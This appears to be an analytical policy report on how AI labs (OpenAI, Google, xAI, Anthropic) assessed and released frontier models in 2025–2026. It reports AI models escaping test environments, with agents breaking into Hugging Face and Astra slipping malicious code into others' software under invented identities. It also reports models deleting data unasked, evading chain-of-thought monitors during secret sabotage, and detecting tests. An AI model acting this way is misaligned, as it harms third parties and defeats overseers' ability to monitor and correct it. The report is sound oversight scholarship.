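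The evidence for Astra's safeguards against misuse is fairly strong. Without filters outside the model, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cyber requests designed to get round its training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added classifiers that can block an answer while the model is writing it, and stricter limits for accounts that look risky. Four outside firms could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, but found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added defences against them before launch.

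The second danger is harder to assess. OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and placed an easier target nearby that they were not allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's programming work. It flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, compared with 73 for the older model.

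Outside tests were less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise, in some cases by inventing identities to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it went beyond the exercise in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, and the Institute couldn't tell how much this affected its behaviour.

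Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. It found that Astra falsified data much less than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in about half the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra writes less reasoning and is better at controlling it. When its reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions on how to write its chain of thought 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told it to sabotage a task in secret, it sometimes evaded the monitors. In some cases, knowing about the monitoring was enough for it to try to evade them.

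OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. But some of the evidence for this also depends on the chain of thought. In the replayed programming tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the model's reasoning, so a model that revealed less in its reasoning could have been flagged less often without behaving better. The planted-target test avoids this weakness because it measures what the model did, but it covers only one kind of temptation. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a note to the system card that an absence of failures in such tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere.

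OpenAI promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. This could become a useful release condition for Astra's successors, but the company hasn't said what the limit is.

### Who could use which abilities

OpenAI released Astra to its own staff first, starting with a restricted group, and required alignment tests before they could use it as a programming assistant. Business customers got access on 3 September and could use it for defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but not for writing attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI also monitored their use of tools with a system that could pause or end a task. For some requests from other companies' software, the system can raise an alarm but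 can't automatically pause the conversation, and OpenAI warns that "harmful actions can occur before it intervenes".

A small group of testers got access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra will do much more for users in the programme. When asked to write a demonstration attack for a known type of flaw, the standard version completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 per cent. Defenders need such demonstrations to tell which flaws are urgent. Individuals who want access must verify their identity and turn on extra account security.

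OpenAI acknowledged to Axios that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Like Anthropic with Fable 5, OpenAI started with strict safeguards and planned to relax them. It said it would widen access as its safeguards became more precise and its checks on users became stronger, but it did not set a standard for either.

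Access to Astra widened quickly, and by 29 September some subscribers could use it through dots. GPT-6 Sol and Luna, released the week before, reached only High in cybersecurity, so OpenAI gave them the same safeguards as the previous generation. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, under 5 November. By early December the public could use a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, three months after OpenAI limited the first version to businesses.

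### Followed, reinterpreted or rewritten?

The table compares the main provisions of the framework with what OpenAI did.

| Provision in the 2025 framework | What OpenAI did with Astra | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development at Critical until safeguards are specified | Paused work that didn't meet new security requirements and continued the rest | Only on a loose reading |
| Sufficiently reduce the risk during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring, and held back its largest training run until 28 August | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement |
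| Sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Leadership found the safeguards sufficient, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement |
| Announce any change made because of a competitor | Justified the release by its own safeguards | Clause apparently not used |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Released Astra under the April 2025 version | No |

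The promise to halt development is the most open to dispute. On a loose reading, OpenAI had to halt only until it wrote down what safeguards a Critical model needs. It published a list of stricter controls in its first announcement, so the halt could have ended the day it began. On a stricter reading, the framework also requires safeguards that work, so all development of Astra should have stopped until they were in place.

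OpenAI decided case by case which work could continue. This is sensible if the purpose is to stop a dangerous model from escaping or attacking something, because a well-isolated experiment adds little risk. Some of the continuing work was safety research, which OpenAI moved to the new environments first. Even so, most people who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected all development to stop. OpenAI described its new controls across several posts and seems not to have published them as a single Critical standard that outsiders could compare with its treatment of Astra.

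To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the problem within a day, accepted delays and extra costs, and published results that made its model look bad. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called the pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, she argued that companies need to take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than pause for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the effort legitimate but said its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. OpenAI did face market pressure, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public and released Astra two days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

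Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology had worried in 2025 that companies would downgrade a risk just as their models approached it. With Astra, OpenAI instead kept its cyber threshold and placed the model above it. Anthropic had removed a threshold in February as its models came close to it.

Bogen's worry could still prove right, because OpenAI is changing the rule after its first use. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework now that its models were reaching the Critical thresholds. Experience with a Critical model should help OpenAI write a better framework, but it also gives the company an incentive to set a standard that its handling of Astra would have met.

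### Safety cases and reviews before each stage

During the second pause, OpenAI described part of its new approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. The paper argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't reach the internet, explain which barriers prevent it, and include the results of attempts to break through them.

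Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI and admits that making them as rigorous as in those industries will be hard, because models develop unexpected abilities at each new level. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and how to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaves.

If OpenAI has to make a safety case before training continues, its protections should be ready by the time a dangerous ability appears. The burden of proof would also fall on the people who want to go ahead. Under the existing framework, the company generally tests a model, finds that it has crossed a threshold and then adds protections. This is roughly what happened with Astra, and staff had to stop work already under way and move it to more secure systems.

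In November OpenAI described the safeguards it now uses at each stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The first review comes well before public launch and would have been useful in July, when the trouble came from unreleased models.

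Astra's system card gives some idea of how such a review might go. OpenAI had one clearly bad result, the decline in monitorability, and decided that better results on alignment outweighed it. Reviewers can always make this kind of trade-off unless the company specifies in advance which bad results can't be offset by good ones. OpenAI has since proposed monitorability as the first check in a set of limits shared by all developers, but did not specify a pass mark, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Outsiders may learn more about the reviews from the embedded evaluators the company began to admit in November.

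OpenAI seems not to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In May, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, it described the existing version as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. In September it was still working on a framework for the new safety documents. Its published rule for Critical models is therefore still a promise to halt until it has specified the safeguards, although it has been selling a Critical model since September.

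## Risk assessments at launch: Gemini, Grok and Claude

OpenAI published its test results for Astra in a system card, so outsiders can debate whether it should have released the model. In 2025 Google and xAI each released a flagship model without a system card and published the card weeks later. Both have since published their cards more promptly, though xAI's recent cards put more weight on what its models can do for customers. Anthropic has added a second document, the Risk Report, which it publishes at regular intervals instead of at launches.

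### What an assessment should contain

A good launch assessment gives readers enough information to disagree with the company. The company should list its tests and state which version of the model it tested, because training can continue afterwards. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for example, discloses that the company tested a "near-final" version. If a model answers 60 per cent of the questions on a virology test correctly, readers need to know whether experts manage 20 per cent or 90 per cent, and what score would have triggered stronger safeguards. The company should also describe those safeguards, report how well they withstood attack, and name any outside testers and the access they had.

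Companies differ a lot in how much of their risk assessments they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the results that seven developers had published by July 2025. For biology and chemistry, the institute counted more than ten evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which take up 16 pages of the system card. One was a trial of how much the model helps people trying to acquire a biological weapon. The institute found no such evaluation for DeepSeek's R1.

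When a company publishes a model card after launch, nobody outside the company can check its reasoning while it could still change its mind about the release, and the first customers have to choose without the test results. The company may still have tested the model before launch.

Microsoft, which sells other developers' models through its Azure cloud service, warns on its page for xAI's *Grok 4.3* that it found the model "less safe than other models" it had evaluated and offered in the same way. Grok 4.3 was more likely to produce hateful, sexual or violent content and easier to jailbreak. A customer who reads this before choosing a model can add filters or buy a different one. If the warning came two months later, the customer might already have built a product around Grok.

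### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, anyone could use it for free, and Google published nothing about safety testing. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental".

At the Seoul summit, Google had committed to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments (Fortune, 2025). Those commitments seemed to cover this case. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming".

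Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after it released the model. The six-page card left Google's tests for dangerous abilities to separate reports, "including one coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the card's information on safety evaluations "meager", Fortune reported. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

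In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter from PauseAI accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google's explanation that the early version was experimental has some merit, because a full report on every trial version would take time that could go into fixing its faults. But calling a model experimental doesn't change what people can do with it, and on 26 March someone who wanted help with a cyberattack had the same access as a programmer who wanted to try it out.

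Google also changed its labels. It called the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in its April model card. When it updated the card in May, it renamed that version "Experimental (03-25)" and used "Preview" for a newer one. A disclosure promise that depends on such labels is hard to enforce because the company chooses them.

Google planned one detailed technical report for each family of models and intended to publish the next one after the 2.5 series became generally available, so the fullest account would come only after access was widest. The report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in June. By July the Future of Life Institute could find numerical results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and it rated their level of detail as moderate.

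### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro, which it launched on 18 November 2025. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of its cards, gives the same day as the date the Gemini 3 Pro card was last published or updated, so the card came out no later than launch day. In *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google wrote that it had included more essential information than in previous cards.

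Google put the details of its risk assessment in a separate document from the same month, *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, named after its Frontier Safety Framework. The report explains how Google chose the scenarios it worried about, so critics can challenge that choice as well as the scores. For CBRN weapons, staff used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement to identify ways the model could plausibly help someone cause severe harm. They then estimated the likely harm, but considered these estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

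Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. On 30 September 2026, it gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and said it would expand access after additional testing, as Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. Google's promise of more testing resembles a release condition, but Mills reports no result that the model had to achieve. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could all use the model.

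The documents for Argon are much longer than the six pages of April 2025. The list of cards has an Argon entry for 13 October, and on the same day Google published a safety post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, runs to more than 90 pages. Google assesses the model against its capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It reports outside testing for each of the three kinds of misuse and tests how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. It also considers whether Argon might recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

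Google reports that it found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, but that AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. An outsider would struggle to check either finding without access to Google's staff and records, so embedded evaluators would help here.

Google employees used Argon before any of this appeared. Tulsee Doshi, who leads Gemini products at Google DeepMind, told Mills in September that many employees had relied on it in recent weeks for their hardest coding and research problems. The card was published too late to inform outsiders about the risks of that internal use.

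Google followed Argon within weeks with a stronger model, Carbon. Kavukcuoglu announced it on 28 October and highlighted its cybersecurity skills (*Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). General release came on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Google DeepMind's list of cards had no entry for Carbon on 5 November. The company hadn't broken a promise at that point, because general release was still five days away, but people who wanted to judge the model after its announcement had to wait.

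### What Google's framework promises

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The current version is 3.1 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). Its core components are identifying dangerous levels of capability, detecting when a model reaches them "throughout the model lifecycle", preparing safeguards, and involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". The core components don't include publishing the results by a certain date.

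Google's website directs readers to safety reports for the full results of its evaluations and to model cards for summaries. Google has followed this practice for Gemini 3 Pro and Argon. The website sets no deadline for publication, however, so it gives readers less to rely on than a promise to publish on launch day would. Google was more specific about governments in version 3.0 of the framework, where it said it would aim to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

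### Grok 4 and its successors

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Eight days later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that it still had no system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said at the time that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations. That may well be true, but without the results, outsiders couldn't tell what the company had found or how it had responded.

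xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch. In it the company refers to its Risk Management Framework and divides severe risks into malicious use and loss of control. The final version of that framework has the same date as the card. xAI had published a draft in February and promised a revised version within three months, a deadline it missed. It therefore launched its most capable model while its safety framework was still a draft.

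xAI's next cards came on time. It dated the card for Grok 4 Fast 19 September 2025 and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) 17 November, the days it released the models. *Grok 4.1 Model Card* reports that the model answered 7 per cent of a set of requests that violate xAI's safety policy when it reasoned before replying, and 5 per cent when it didn't. On AgentHarm, a test that asks AI agents to carry out harmful tasks, the figures were 14 and 4 per cent. xAI wrote the first set of requests itself and had another AI model grade the answers, so these rates are hard to compare with other companies' results.

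Such tests also provide little information about features that a company adds later. In late December 2025, the social network X, which xAI had bought that March, added a button for editing posted pictures with Grok. People used it to undress women in photographs, and some did the same with pictures of children. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Five days later, after regulators in several countries had objected, X said it had blocked all users from using that account to put real people in revealing clothing.

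The company said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that it removed such material and reported offenders where necessary. Musk wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He said that Grok refuses illegal requests and that the company immediately fixes the fault if hostile prompts produce something unexpected.

Some users set out to misuse the feature, but asking an image editor to undress someone is an obvious form of abuse that testers could have tried in an afternoon. xAI's November card already described filters for child sexual abuse material and a refusal test that used single requests to the model, but neither was a substitute for testing the feature itself. A release condition could have been as simple as "Grok refuses to undress real people in our tests", and X had the restriction working about three weeks after the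 feature appeared.

### From safety cards to capability cards

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, and xAI now also trades as SpaceXAI. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, is still organised around risk and aims to assess the model's "safety profile". It covers malicious use and loss of control, then reports tests of the model's abilities in CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation under the newer Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework.

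By the summer, the company described the purpose of its cards differently. It released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) focused mainly on the model's low price. SpaceXAI wrote in *Grok 4.5 Model Card* that the card's "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities, meaning its strengths and limitations, and so "inform where this model is most useful". The company staged the release, planning to bring Grok 4.5 to its consumer apps and X "at a later date", but the card gives no condition for that step alongside the plan.

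Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). In *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, SpaceXAI promised to "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". Customers who disliked Anthropic's interventions would probably welcome this. But it also means SpaceXAI can't use Anthropic's method of handling risky requests, at least not without telling the user, and has to rely on refusals, filters and account checks instead.

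In September the company announced Grok 4.7, which it said had its "best-calibrated safeguards to date" (*Introducing Grok 4.7*, 2026). "Best-calibrated" could mean that the model answers fewer dangerous requests, refuses fewer harmless ones, or both. A customer would need both rates to know which, but the announcement's comparison table covers prices and performance in work such as programming, law and medicine.

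### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a new Risk Report every three to six months, with information no more than 30 days old at publication. The report must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

In each report, Anthropic has to describe how its models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, and how well its safeguards work. It then estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It also has to disclose cases where it departed from the safeguards it described in the previous report. Most launch documents don't include this kind of disclosure, because at launch a company can only describe what it intends to do.

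Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every few months, so models would often launch between reports. Claude Fable 5, for instance, came out on 9 June 2026, 66 days before the next report on 14 August. Anthropic therefore also promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to provide the analysis. A system card can serve as the separate analysis.

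Anthropic may redact the public version for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading. It promises to acknowledge each redaction and to try to give a short reason. These notices can give readers little information. Anthropic's first report, from February 2026, lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted", between a description of the company's protection levels and a section on the security of model weights.

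Outside reviewers are supposed to make up for this. They receive a version with almost nothing removed and publish their view of the reasoning, the risk estimates and the redactions. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. But the company has to commission a review only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic can publish a heavily redacted report about less capable models without a review unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

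The first report got an outside review anyway. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research and published its findings on 8 May, more than two months after the report. It expected Anthropic to change the public text in line with points in its updated review, so the review seems to have had some effect. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR pointed out that Anthropic's models had become too good for most of its autonomy tests, so the company based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, a weakness that casual readers could easily miss.

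A survey of employees can be good evidence, since they use the models all day. But 16 people is a small sample, and employees may not want to conclude that their company has crossed a dangerous threshold. METR could weigh this evidence better than the public could because Anthropic had also given it a confidential supplement.

### The 186 pages of August 2026

Anthropic's second report, published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July, the earliest cutoff the rules allow. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the company considered three main dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company worked out the first in more formal detail than the other two.

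Anthropic still rated the risks as low, but with less confidence. It raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its rating for automated research stayed at "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the company as less confident in that rating because the models had also outgrown its best tests for automated research.

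The report also revealed "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. It was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If Anthropic had published such reports only at launch, the public might never have heard of Model 2.

The most embarrassing disclosure was that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers weren't running on conversations with the company's contractors for the first eleven months after their introduction in May 2025, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and Anthropic knows more about them, so the danger was probably much lower than if the filters had failed for everyone. Still, such a large gap went unnoticed for a long time, and Anthropic released several models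 during it.

Anthropic concluded that it didn't need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards, and Axios reported that the company wasn't slowing development broadly. The classifier gap is a reason to doubt Anthropic's reasoning, because the company had thought it was following that safeguard too and discovered almost a year later that it wasn't. Its argument would have been stronger if it had also shown how quickly it would notice the next failure.

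Readers can make this criticism only because Anthropic supplied the evidence for it. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of these reports but decided he was wrong, because the company revealed alarming facts it could have withheld. He was moderately reassured, assuming Anthropic wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". An outside reviewer with full access could test that assumption.

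### How long the public waited

The table covers launches for which both dates are known. It counts from the day people outside the company could first use the model.

| Model | Release date | Document and date | Gap in days | Dangerous-capability results included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 | No, left to later reports |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Technical report, June 2025 | At least 68 | Yes |
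| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | System card, 22 May 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card, 20 August 2025 | 42 | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | Model card, 19 September 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Model card, 17 November 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Model card, 18 November 2025 | 0 | Summary, with details in a separate report |
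| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, selected organisations | System card, 7 April 2026 | 0 | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, selected organisations; 13 October, everyone | Model card, listed under 13 October 2026 | Up to 13; 0 from general release | Yes, with details in a separate report |

Publishing a model card on launch day helps customers, who can read it before they adopt the model. But it gives outsiders no time to influence the launch, because the company has already decided to release the model. Outsiders have that time only if the company publishes its assessment during a limited preview. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and critics had nine weeks to study its card before a model of the same class went on general sale.

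## Pledges to slow down and what investors are told

System cards and Risk Reports describe models that already exist. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also made promises about future models and how fast they would build them. Anthropic also had to explain its plans to investors because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down the improvement of its models. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was a July incident at OpenAI, in which a group of AI agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI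 developers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says the attack involved more than 17,000 actions over one weekend. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders should confirm that they have. It doesn't require companies to stop training models. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

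His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This requires the competitors' consent and, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

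The only step Anthropic committed to alone doesn't slow development. Evaluators can report that the company is breaking its own rules, but the essay sets no limit on how fast it can develop AI. The steps that would slow development depend on competitors and governments. This is consistent with Anthropic's safety framework, which no longer included a promise to pause after the company removed it in February.

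Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the plan within hours, although Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed. Endorsing it committed them to little, since most of it takes effect only once everybody else has agreed. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter on pacing, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed.

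In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and boasting of a $30 trillion market. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Selling shares to the public doesn't rule out slowing down, and the money could pay for safety work. Karpf's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

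### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei's sequel of 30 November went further. Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation, which Parekh summarises. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test the models, with the power to block releases and internal training.
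- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy a model past certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

If Congress passed such a law, a company could no longer waive its own release conditions. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he thinks complying with the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued when its carelessness causes harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points.

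Amodei also listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. According to Parekh, he calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Anthropic has pledged to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that is ahead of the existing ones before letting that model help develop stronger ones. Safety and security teams can use it immediately. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a new model made research 1.5 times as fast, the work Anthropic does at the old speed during a 14-day wait would take a little over nine days with the new model. The 14-day wait would therefore delay research by about five days, and the wait Amodei wants would delay it by 20 to 30.

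Anthropic also put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January, to make its model weights harder to steal and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described the delay as proactive and not a response to a security incident. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He also said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). January is the earliest month in which Anthropic would begin training the model, though some headlines suggest that the model will come out then.

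Anthropic's separate pause in general releases affects models the company has already trained, and lasts until the classifiers that block misuse have improved. Like Anthropic's earlier release conditions, this one has no pass mark, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether the classifiers have improved enough.

Anthropic is also moving staff from the teams that make models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens of engineers and researchers have already moved, and more than 100 others are following, including several of the most senior. In the spring, outside analysts suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing for its safety goals. The transfer is a large step in that direction, but it doesn't prevent the company from moving people back.

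### OpenAI's shared limits

On the same day as Amodei's sequel, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

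OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and raising that chance to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5, so lower is better. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has published its own scores.

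A shared measure would make it harder for companies to choose whichever test suits them. But perplexity only measures how well a model predicts text, and a company can train a model to be much better at hacking without improving its perplexity much. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* explains that OpenAI wants to use the score alongside other tests. Even then, the score would only determine when a company needs to show that its safeguards are adequate.

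Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen to one that didn't. The threshold is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but OpenAI doesn't say what evidence would settle that, so nobody can tell from the proposal whether Astra, which was harder to monitor than its predecessor, would have passed. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar criticism of a policy blueprint that OpenAI had published earlier in the year. It found that OpenAI had worked out in detail how federal law should override state law, but not how to define or measure the thresholds.

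OpenAI has also promised in its Preparedness Framework to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and this promise doesn't depend on an industry agreement. Lehane (2026) repeated it in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, adding that if certain safety standards can't be met without slowing down, the standards should come first.

### A timetable for automating research

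In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI's internal goals were to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might completely fail to reach them. He also described five layers of safety work, from the model's values to the security of the system around it, but he gave dates only for the research goals.

OpenAI seems to have roughly met the first goal. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI's researchers had run a record number of experiments per person in mid-August. Several teams had stopped holding office hours to help colleagues with technical problems because agents now did much of that work. A person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers rarely handed over high-level planning. A human intern would probably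 need at least as much help. But OpenAI had published no test for the goal, so it could have declared success with considerably better or worse agents.

The safety work was in a worse state that month. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for "extreme caution" about machine intelligence, and on 20 September the company stopped training its most capable models because one of them had gained access to the internet. A year after setting the timetable, OpenAI had agents that could do much of an intern's work, but it couldn't reliably keep its research models inside their test environments. If Altman had also promised secure test environments by September 2026, the public would have known that OpenAI had missed that deadline.

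OpenAI has since described the second goal more loosely. In a 2026 post quoted by The Decoder, the company says it believes that AI working with its staff may do "a significant fraction of our research" by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki now oppose full automation, which they call unfulfilling and dangerous. Lehane likewise wrote that automated researchers should work under human supervision, and that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. These statements add a safety condition to the timetable but no test for whether it has been met. The new wording also makes the goal easier to reach, since "a significant fraction" could mean a fifth of the research or most of it.

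### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic filed a prospectus, a document that describes a company to potential investors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover risks. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

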